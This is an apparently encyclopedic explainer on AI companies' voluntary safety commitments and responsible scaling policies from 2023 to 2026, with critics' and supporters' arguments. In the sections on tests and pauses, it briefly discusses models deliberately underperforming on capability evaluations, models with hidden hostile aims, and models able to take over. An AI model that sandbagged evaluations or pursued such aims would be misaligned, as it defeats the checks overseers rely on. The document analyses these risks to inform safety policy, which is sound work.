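# Voluntary commitments and responsible scaling policies in AI safety, 2023 to 2026

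## What AI companies promised in 2023 and 2024

A voluntary commitment in AI safety is a company's public promise that no law requires and no authority enforces. In 2023 and 2024, most leading AI developers made such promises about severe risks from frontier models, the most capable models of the day. The US government brokered one set, the White House commitments, in July 2023. The British and South Korean governments announced another at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Between the two, individual companies began to publish their own policies for assessing and managing these risks, known generally as frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and called it a responsible scaling policy (RSP).

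These promises mattered a great deal to the AI safety community (the researchers, funders, nonprofits and company staff who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI). Many of them expected the promises to help bring about regulation. Critics suspected safety-washing, which means presenting conduct as a safety measure to gain trust or avoid regulation while doing little to reduce risk. Judging either view requires knowing what the companies promised, and the wording was often narrower than the announcements suggested.

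### Spring 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, the strongest language model then available to the public. About a week later, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

On 4 May 2023, senior US officials met the heads of four companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google (White House, 2023). The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) set out the message for them, which was that companies have "a fundamental responsibility" to make sure their products are safe before release.

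Later that month, several of the same executives signed a much starker warning. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, carried a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

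No US law dealt with frontier models at this point. The administration had issued a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, had published a framework for managing AI risk, but both were guidance. Congress was holding hearings. The law firm DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) predicted that binding rules would take time and suggested that voluntary commitments could provide "some measure of accountability" until then.

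### The White House commitments

The White House announced the commitments on 21 July 2023. Seven companies signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised to do eight things:

1. Red-team their models, both internally and with independent experts. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it could fail or do harm. The text asks for "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication, and bias.
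2. Share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get around safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce risk from a model, such as filters against misuse or protection against theft.
3. Protect unreleased model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, for example through bug bounties.
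5. Develop watermarks or similar mechanisms so that people can recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish a report with each significant new model on its abilities, its limits and the safety tests behind it.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Outsiders can check whether a company runs a bug bounty or publishes a report with a new model, as some of the commitments require, but they can't see who has access to the weights or how hard the red team tried. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) notes that the text sets no common series of tests, no precise standard for watermarks and no level of detail for the reports. The Associated Press's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*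 (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) reports that some of the commitments call for outside oversight without detailing who will audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

A bigger gap, in light of what came later, is that no test result required a company to withhold a model. When red-teaming a new model, a signatory had to check whether it could help with biological weapons. If it could, the company had to describe its testing in a public report, as far as it could responsibly disclose the results, and could then release the model anyway. The preamble includes a duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them, but none of the eight commitments makes this a condition for release.

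The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to follow them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, wanted Congress to "hardwire these actions", in a remark that WilmerHale quoted. Some of the industry seemed to agree. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on the day they were announced that his company would support a licensing regime for highly capable models. James Steyer, who ran the nonprofit Common Sense Media, told reporters that many technology companies had failed to keep voluntary pledges before.

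Commitments in the July text that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text's examples of that frontier are GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. This limit applies to five of the eight commitments: red-teaming, protection of weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports. The most concrete promises therefore covered no publicly available model on the day of signing. The text also gives no measure of overall power, and the word "current" leaves it unclear whether the bar stayed at the level of GPT-4 or rose with every new release.

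Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Some of these were far from the frontier, and a company whose best model trailed GPT-4 could have kept releasing models without the July clause ever applying. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". It therefore applied to each signatory's next more powerful model, however far the company was behind the leaders. Neither version covered a smaller or cheaper model that was weaker than the company's own best.

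The September text is also softer in places. Companies had to give attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Red-teaming and information sharing became subject to privacy law and contractual obligations. The text also adds that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. These changes are reasonable for a group that includes a chip maker and a data-labelling company, but each gives signatories another reason to do less.

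The administration called the second round "an important bridge to government action", and in October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that built on the commitments. Apple joined on 26 July 2024, in a third round that brought the total to 16 companies. The White House announcement that day, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), also reported that federal agencies had finished every task the order set for its first 270 days, including draft guidelines from the new US AI Safety Institute on how developers should test for misuse.

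### Anthropic's responsible scaling policy

Anthropic's RSP took effect on 19 September 2023, a week after the second White House round. The researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models and is now called METR, had been developing the general idea behind it. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice.

If-then commitments supplied the link between testing and action that the White House text lacked. An if-then commitment is a promise of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with a delay if they are not. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. A capability evaluation tests whether a model has such an ability. The idea appealed partly because a company would have to put expensive safeguards in place only when a model was dangerous enough to need them, so people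 who disagreed about how soon that would happen could still agree on the rule.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) covers only catastrophic risks. Anthropic defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it. The policy covers two sources of such risk. People could misuse a model, for instance to make biological weapons, or a model could act on its own in ways neither its developer nor its users intended.

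The policy centres on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are numbered tiers of required safeguards. Anthropic modelled them loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

- **ASL-1** is for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018.
- **ASL-2** is for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be of much use, or offer little that a search engine does not. Anthropic put Claude 2 here and thought the same was likely true of its competitors' models.
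- **ASL-3** is for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that show early signs of being able to replicate on their own. For replication Anthropic set a number: a 50% success rate across a list of test tasks.
- **ASL-4** and above had no definition yet. Anthropic offered some guesses, and promised to write the ASL-4 definition and tests before it trained any ASL-3 model.

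The policy set two kinds of safeguards for each level, because it separated the danger of possessing a model from the danger of letting people use it. Containment measures, aimed mainly at preventing theft, had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model at that level. For ASL-3, criminals and terrorists had to be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and states had to be unable to steal them without significant expense. Deployment measures covered the risks from use. Anthropic could release an ASL-3 model only if world-class experts had spent at least many dozens of hours testing it in each area of danger without getting significant help with a catastrophic attack. Anthropic expected both kinds of safeguards to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two.

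**When to test.** Anthropic's policy set a testing schedule meant to give warning before a model became dangerous. The company would run evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in technique. It would also run them every three months, to catch gains from better fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level of real concern. A model that narrowly avoided triggering the tests should therefore still be below that level at the next round, after a fourfold increase.

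These promises depend on tests being able to detect dangerous capabilities. Anthropic admitted that nobody could put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. Tests may therefore be unable to show whether a model's risk is low or high.

**What happens at a threshold.** If a model triggered an evaluation and the next level's containment measures were already in place, Anthropic would switch them on and carry on training. Otherwise it would pause and study the model, and three outcomes were possible:

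- The evaluation turns out to have been too cautious. Anthropic writes a better one, amends the policy and resumes training.
- The model really is close to the next level. Training stays stopped until that level has a definition and its containment measures are in place.
- The model has already passed the threshold. Anthropic locks down the weights at once, and its senior executives decide whether the danger is great enough to delete them.

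There was no branch for a study that ended in the grey zone.

The 2023 RSP contains, in bold type, a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or releasing models while the required safeguards are missing. Anthropic undertook to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures. It also promised to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause. The company's announcement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, used slightly weaker wording, saying that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause. Anthropic later adopted the stronger reading in its October 2024 revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which summarized the original as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm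 without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's 2023 RSP had one explicit, narrow exception. In an extreme emergency, Anthropic could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible. This is much tighter than what later debates call an escape clause, which lets a company relax its promise if competitors do not keep similar ones. A footnote in the policy rules out one version of that argument by stating that if other companies' language models pose a catastrophic risk, that does not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so.

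Anthropic could change any part of its Responsible Scaling Policy with the approval of its board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders it had set up to choose some of the company's directors. It had to include each change in the public document before the change took effect. Anthropic expected most updates to be small, but it accepted no limit on their content, and the trust could not veto them. The pause commitment would therefore last only as long as the board supported it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* web page lists eight versions up to May 2026, including a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026.

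Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had to report to the board and the trust every quarter and name any deficiencies. The 2023 policy gave no outside body the power to decide whether Anthropic had kept its commitments.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. The framework tracks four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each gets a score of low, medium, high or critical. On biological weapons, for instance, a model scores "high" if it gives real help to someone who has taken an introductory undergraduate biology course, and "critical" if it gives such help to anyone. OpenAI would score every model first without safeguards and then with them. It could release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could further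 develop only models that scored "high" or below.

Anthropic listed in advance the safeguards that an ASL-3 model would need, whereas OpenAI set the level of risk that could remain and left the choice of safeguards for later. OpenAI's approach is more flexible but relies more on the second score. The document is not quite consistent about how firm the limit on release is, since in one passage OpenAI writes that it is "aiming to" keep the remaining risk at medium or below. A Safety Advisory Group, appointed by OpenAI's leadership, would review the evidence and recommend what to do, but the leadership could decide without it. The chief executive, or someone he designated, would make the final decision, and the board could reverse it. OpenAI also promised audits by independent third parties, at intervals set by the advisory group or when the leadership or the board asked for them.

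Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024 with its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), which sets out seven thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. One is the ability to significantly speed up AI research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

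Google DeepMind's framework was the most tentative of the three. The company called it exploratory and aimed to put it into practice by early 2025. It described five levels of security and four levels of protection for deployed models, but had not yet worked out which level each threshold would require. If a model reached the warning stage before safeguards were ready, the company would either pause further deployment or development, or "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The company's announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), added that any response should take into account "the overall balance of benefits and risks". Anthropic's 2023 text has no comparable balancing test once a model has crossed a threshold. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework also left for future work the risks from misaligned AI, meaning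 systems that act against human interests of their own accord.

### The Seoul commitments

By May 2024, three leading companies had frameworks, each with its own thresholds and its own idea of what crossing one would mean. Four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit that 16 companies had agreed to produce such policies. The summit followed one that Britain had hosted in November 2023.

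Nine of the first signatories had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the other seven with their home countries: xAI (United States), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China). The UK government highlighted the Chinese and Emirati signatories and called the agreement a world first.

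The text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), takes over all eight White House commitments in a single paragraph, as "current best practices" that the companies would follow. It then turns the approach of the RSP into a general outline. Each company agreed to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
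- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately reduced them, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples;
- explain which safeguards would keep risks below those thresholds;
- set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold, and continue only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below;
- assign responsibility and resources within the company, and report publicly on how it was carrying all this out.

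The fourth point contains the document's strongest commitment. In the extreme, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. None of the White House commitments went nearly this far. Companies on three continents had now accepted, at least on paper, that some models should not be built until someone knows how to make them safe.

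How much the sentence binds companies depends on the thresholds, which each company was to set for itself. The text asks for "input from trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", but gives none of them a right to approve the result. A threshold could rest on a model's abilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. A company that set its threshold high enough, or described it vaguely enough, could sign in good faith and never have to stop anything. The text makes this harder by stating that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But it required companies to explain only how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging their risks and compliance, so a company could acceptably answer that outsiders had no part.

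These commitments covered more models than the White House commitments did. They defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a model only had to equal the most advanced ones to be covered. As with Anthropic's RSP, the companies kept the right to change their approaches. The approaches "may evolve", provided that the companies announce the changes and give reasons.

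The Seoul text also set a deadline, which the White House text did not. Every signatory was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This was the easiest promise in the document to check, because a framework would either exist by then or not. The UK government added more organisations to its official list of signatories on 7 February 2025, and Longterm Wiki, a reference site, puts the total at 20, with Nvidia among the newcomers. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025), published the same day, restated the two limits in the company's 2023 framework. OpenAI would release only models rated "medium" risk or below, and would continue developing only those rated "high" or below.

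AI companies themselves did most of the work of setting the standards, judging compliance and enforcing the promises they made in 2023 and 2024. Under a law on frontier models, a legislature or an agency would normally write the standard, a regulator or a court would judge compliance, and a breach would lead to a penalty.

| Promise | Who set the standard | Who judged compliance | What followed a breach |
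|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023, September 2023, July 2024) | The White House and the companies agreed the text; each company chose its own tests and level of detail | Each company; the text names no auditor | No penalty in the text |
| Company frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | Each company, which could also revise it | The company's own staff, executives and board; OpenAI also promised outside audits | Internal steps, such as a report to the board or, at Anthropic, a review and a change of policy; no outside penalty |
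| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Two governments announced a common outline; each company set its own thresholds | Each company, which had to explain what part outsiders played, if any | No penalty in the text; companies promised public reporting |

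## The argument for if-then commitments and the objections of 2023

The frameworks of 2023 and 2024 mostly left AI companies to judge themselves. The people who had proposed such frameworks knew this and expected governments to take over much of that job. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect, sets out their reasoning most fully. METR credited Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanked Holden Karnofsky, of the funder Open Philanthropy, for help with framing and language.

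### From test to decision

METR thought a good policy needed five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. One of its examples concerns biological weapons. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably already build a dangerous one, and METR worried that a future model might give would-be terrorists that expertise by guiding them through the laboratory work in detail.

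Limits are observations that would show a company's current protections no longer suffice. METR defined the biological limit only loosely in 2023. Karnofsky put numbers on a similar limit in 2024, in a primer on if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He imagined a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months available, and no deep expertise. A model would reach the limit if its advice gave that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A follow-up for Carnegie in December 2024 proposed limits for other capabilities, including automating AI research or greatly speeding it up.

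Protections are the measures the company needs before it can safely handle a model past the limit. For this case, METR named two: preventing anyone, including the company's own staff, from getting the model to help with a weapon, and securing the weights against theft, because a thief could get around the restrictions.

Evaluation is harder because nobody can run the most informative experiment, which would be to give ordinary people the model and see whether they could build and release a weapon. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky described some substitutes. Volunteers could attempt comparable laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen. A human expert could play the part of the model in a chat, to show which steps people most need help with. Testers could also ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which was the usual method at the time.

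The question tests are easy to run, but they are reassuring only when a model does badly. Answering questions is easier than coaching a novice through building a weapon, so a model that can't do the first presumably can't do the second. A model that answers well may or may not be dangerous. These tests therefore become less informative as models improve, which is one way to end up in the grey zone, where tests can't show whether a model's risk is low or high. Better prompting or tools may also bring out abilities that testers missed. Karnofsky's answer was a buffer like Anthropic's, so that the safeguards are required before a model reaches the limit.

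The response is what the company does if a model passes the limit before the protections are ready. In METR's example, a company that can't prevent misuse doesn't deploy the model, even internally. If it can't secure the model's weights, it protects them as well as it can and develops no further models with such abilities until its security improves. If it can do both, it can continue developing and deploying models. METR also considered much more extreme abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction. Adequate protection against those might need major advances in basic science, and METR suggested that a policy could commit the company to pause indefinitely until those advances were made.

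Accountability means the company makes sure its staff follow the policy, lets important outsiders verify this, and does not change the policy in a rushed or opaque way. In its summary of this component, METR asks for outside criticism but does not mention an outsider who could overrule the company.

### What the designers hoped for

An if-then commitment was supposed to change what people inside a company worked on by giving them a deadline, which a general principle of caution does not. If a company has promised to secure its weights before it builds a certain kind of model, and expects to be able to build one in two years, its security team has two years to do the work. As METR put it, the policy commits a developer to succeed at protective measures if it wants to keep scaling past the point of danger. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment cited some early evidence from Anthropic,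 which had reported that its security, red-teaming and other safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard in time. This is the company's own account, and it concerns effort more than results. The mechanism also depends on staff believing that the company would stop scaling if the protections were not ready.

The designers also saw the policies as practice for regulation. Nobody yet knew which tests to run, how often to run them, or which safeguards each danger required, and companies could experiment with these faster than legislatures could. METR hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies while companies learned from following them. Eventually regulators would be able to start from practices that companies had already tested and hire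 people with experience. METR did not expect regulators to copy the companies' standards, since outsiders would probably want stricter ones.

A year later, in his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky gave an example timetable. More institutions would publish commitments over the next one to two years, formal industry standards and outside audits would follow, and policymakers could start writing rules once the practices had matured, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar point at the British AI summit in November 2023. *On responsible scaling policies (RSPs)* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the debate, quotes him as saying that RSPs were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it".

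Supporters also hoped that if-then commitments could win agreement from people who disagreed about how near the danger was. Someone who thought the danger remote or imaginary would give up little by agreeing, beyond the cost of some testing. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, made this case in 2024, when opponents of AI legislation were calling for "evidence-based policy". It argued that if-then commitments were evidence-based because no restriction applies until a test gives a reason for it.

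Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's RSP, argued in an October 2023 essay that the strictest conditions would apply only to future, more powerful models, and that companies and governments are much more willing to sacrifice potential future value than value they already have. Karnofsky, writing in *We're not ready* the same month, thought the most valuable step was to get people to agree that some conditions would justify a pause, even if they revised those conditions later.

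People can agree to an if-then commitment without agreeing on what would meet its condition. Those who disagree about how dangerous AI is may well disagree again about what a particular test result shows, and by then a company may have a finished model that it wants to sell. The commitment may only have postponed their argument until stopping would cost the company more.

### How far the case depended on regulation

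METR states on its RSP page that "voluntary commitments will be insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI", and that it does not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future. It rewrote this passage on 26 October 2023, a month after first publishing the page, after some readers worried that it would seem to offer RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate global pause if one could be achieved reliably. The original had already described the policies as a testbed for standards, audits and regulation, but METR added the warning about voluntary commitments only after the criticism.

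Two days before that edit, Christiano had published *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He did not expect every developer to adopt a policy voluntarily, or the policies to get adequate oversight, and he thought the public should demand more safety than companies would choose for themselves. In his view, the risk was large enough that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. He expected RSPs to help regulation by giving regulators information about existing practice and by making serious precautions seem legitimate. He wrote that he would have had "significant reservations" if he had thought they would make regulation harder. He added that he was not an expert in this area, but that people with more policy expertise seemed to him to broadly agree that RSPs would help.

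Christiano still thought the policies had value of their own. He thought a very good policy, implemented effectively, could cut risk dramatically, perhaps tenfold. He did not claim this for the first version of Anthropic's policy, which he called a significant step with a long way to go. He also thought it would be reasonable to complain, even after a tenfold cut, that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction was not "responsible".

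Hubinger's case depended on law more directly, because legislation was a step in his plan:

1. Companies promise to stop scaling when their models reach particular capabilities.
2. Governments use these promises as the basis for binding regulation.
3. Researchers learn to understand the inner workings of models well enough to rule out hidden hostile aims.
4. Governments require companies to demonstrate that understanding before they scale up any model that might be capable of taking over.
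5. Companies either pass this test or stop.

A company that made no promise in the first step would be constrained only if the second step happened. Hubinger offered the plan as one way things could go well, but he did not necessarily expect it to happen and was very worried that any of the steps could fail. In favour of the second step, he argued that governments are good at dealing with industries where 80% of companies have accepted safety standards and the other 20% are moving ahead without them. He called voluntary commitments one of the most historically effective ways to shape regulation, but gave no examples from other industries.

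Karnofsky, who later wrote about which of these hopes had failed, also warned in his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that voluntary promises should not be expected to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He added that any given ability would become cheaper to build over time, which would bring in developers who had promised nothing.

By then the supporters of if-then commitments also disagreed about what the law should require. According to Transformer, some wanted the commitments to stay voluntary, others wanted a law that made each company write and follow a policy of its own choosing, and a third group wanted governments to write the commitments. Transformer favoured the middle position, arguing that companies under competitive pressure would ignore promises that nobody enforced, and that experts knew too little to fix particular thresholds in law.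 This is weaker regulation than Hubinger had in mind, because a company with a bad policy would break no law as long as it followed that policy.

### Missing risk tolerances

Simeon Campos, who was working on AI standards in European and international bodies, argued in October 2023 that RSPs left out the basics of risk management. In a dangerous industry, an operator normally starts by stating how likely and how severe a harm it is willing to accept. It then lists what could go wrong, estimates each risk, and changes the project until the risks fall within that tolerance. His main comparison was nuclear power, where the US regulator requires reactor designs to have a theoretical frequency of core damage of no more than once in 10,000 years. RSPs named the abilities that would trigger safeguards, but gave no figure for the risk that would remain with those safeguards in place.

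This made the policies hard to check. Anthropic had written, for example, that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand, and that if a model did prove able to survive, outsiders could not tell whether the cause was bad management or bad luck. Mowshowitz agreed that this kind of vagueness was a key problem with all the policies. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a research institute's critique of Anthropic's policy, recommended that companies define verifiable risk thresholds.

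Campos also asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew how likely an ASL-3 model was to cause human extinction. Their estimates were well above 1% a year and went as high as 5%. This informal poll is poor evidence for any particular number, but it does show that people who took the policy seriously could read it as permitting a level of risk that no nuclear regulator would accept.

One objection is that any such figure for AI would be a guess, because engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands large language models. Karnofsky conceded in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment that there were "huge open questions" about how big the risks were. Campos had anticipated this objection. Nuclear engineers started estimating the chance of rare accidents in the 1970s, when they had very little data on failures, and he thought making these estimates had helped the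 industry become more careful. His argument seems right, though limited. A company that picks a capability threshold has already made some judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and stating a number would at least let others dispute that judgement.

In a comment on Campos's essay, one defender of RSPs agreed that existing policies were insufficient, but thought the important question was whether adopting them now would make better regulation easier to get later. Campos doubted that there was time. Companies and governments were planning to improve weak rules by revising them repeatedly, and he knew of no industry that had done this within a few years.

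### Whether tests give enough warning

An RSP can fail because its tests miss a danger, or because nobody knows what to do when the tests find one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised the first problem in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, an October 2023 dialogue with someone who supported the policies with reservations. He accepted that researchers could probably tell roughly when an ordinary model was becoming dangerous. But he argued that a company under an RSP has a lot of money at stake in whether its model passes, and will keep adjusting the model until it does. He did not expect any safety test to remain reliable under that pressure.

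The supporter in the dialogue replied that good tests for reaching ASL-3 and ASL-4 should be possible, even if a model deliberately tried to underperform on them, but agreed that tests for deciding when it was safe to move forward again were "very tricky". Hubinger made a similar distinction. He thought that with careful engineering, testers could reliably find out whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried. But nobody knew how to show that a model capable of taking over would not try, and he wanted RSPs to leave an explicit gap where that test should go.

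The two sides were closer on the science than their tone suggests. Both thought tests could warn that a model might be dangerous, but neither thought tests could yet show that a model was safe after such a warning. Christiano put the chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%", but called the evaluations extremely rough. METR acknowledged that it might not be possible to build tests that reliably caught early warning signs without constant false alarms. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which collected experts' views, found that the limits of model evaluations still made it harder to set capability thresholds.

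Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was more worried about what would happen after tests revealed a danger. MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) gives his assessment of the safety policies that companies had submitted to the British government before its November summit. He considered tests "at least harmless" and thought they might make it obvious sooner that a shutdown was necessary. But he knew of no plan for what to do if the tests triggered, the leading companies announced that they couldn't proceed safely, and small research groups turned out to be not far behind. He also did not expect the problems that the companies ran into to be easy to fix.

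Soares also objected that under an RSP a company keeps scaling by default and stops only when some condition is met. He would have been much less alarmed if companies paused by default and resumed only when some condition showed that they really needed to. He wanted panels of independent actuaries to assess each company, because every company would claim to be sufficiently careful. He ranked Anthropic's policy first of the six he reviewed, but thought none of them was close to adequate. Later he and Eliezer Yudkowsky came closer to the objection about missed dangers. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argued that warnings were unlikely to be clear.

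METR's suggestion of an indefinite pause answers part of Soares's question, because it covers what a company should do when it can't make a model safe, but not what anyone should do about the groups trailing it. Karnofsky admitted in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment that if extremely dangerous abilities arrived within a few years, if-then commitments might not be developed enough to contain them. Most of the experts in the 2025 *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* agreed that a company should disclose publicly when it crosses a threshold, but they did not agree on what else it should do.

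### Whether to pause at once

People who wanted an immediate pause thought that conditional promises would postpone it. Akash Wasil, a critic quoted by Mowshowitz, suspected that governments might accept something stricter than letting companies continue until someone proved that a model was highly dangerous. He also warned that political attention is limited, and that RSPs could steer it "toward something weaker". Habryka disliked the name, which implies that a company can scale responsibly and will normally keep scaling. In the dialogue he proposed calling RSPs "conditional pause commitments".

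Hubinger replied that RSPs were "pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask companies and governments to write that condition into an RSP. This doesn't address the difference Soares had pointed to, which is that an RSP lets development continue until a test shows danger, whereas a pause stops it until a test shows safety. The two would have much the same effect if tests were perfect. But the tests that existed could leave it unclear whether many models were dangerous or safe, and in those cases an RSP without a buffer would let the company continue while a pause would not.

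Karnofsky's reply was more of a concession. In *We're not ready*, he gave a 10% to 90% chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something broadly similar, if companies soon developed sufficiently advanced AI on roughly the current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause now, and the pause would cover AI chips and new algorithms as well as large models. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

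Karnofsky worried about a partial pause. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. A ban might cover large training runs but let chips and algorithms keep improving, so that progress would be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. Christiano had similar doubts about a pause that applied only in the West and did not cover hardware. Karnofsky still thought a US law against training models beyond the current scale would probably be good, even with fairly weak enforcement at first. But he thought a pause by executive orders that the next president was likely to overturn would be bad.

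Karnofsky and the pause advocates therefore agreed about much of the danger and disagreed mainly about politics. The advocates thought a modest agreement would use up the support for a stricter one. Karnofsky thought this risk was fairly low. He expected governments to treat the industry's standards as a minimum if there was strong political support for going further, and he thought that without such support, getting companies to accept conditional pauses would be a major gain. Neither side had much evidence in 2023. Mowshowitz thought that whether RSPs did more good than harm could depend on which side was right, and Christiano had made his own support conditional on the same question.

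### A pause under competition

If a company keeps its promise to stop and its competitors don't stop, they may build the same dangerous model a little later and with less care. METR suggested that companies could write an exception for this case into their policies, with demanding conditions. The company would have to believe that the risks from other developers' scaling were unacceptably high, and to have exhausted other ways to prevent them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

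Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment has a much shorter sample escape clause, which lets a company stop adhering to its commitments if someone who is not adhering to them is close to building a more capable model. He referred readers to METR for more detailed language and hoped this situation was not imminent, since the companies likely to build the next generation's best models had shown interest in such commitments. Campos called METR's exception a "white knight clause" and thought it nullified the commitment, because every company believes it is one of the good ones. Mowshowitz thought a company in this position should have to violate its policy openly and accept the consequences.

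Suppose a leading company tests a new model and finds that it could help a novice build a biological weapon. The necessary safeguard will take nine months to develop, and both companies will use it once it exists. A rival is six months behind, works at the same speed and has made no promises. After four months, the leader uses an escape clause, deciding that the rival is close enough to justify going ahead without the safeguard.

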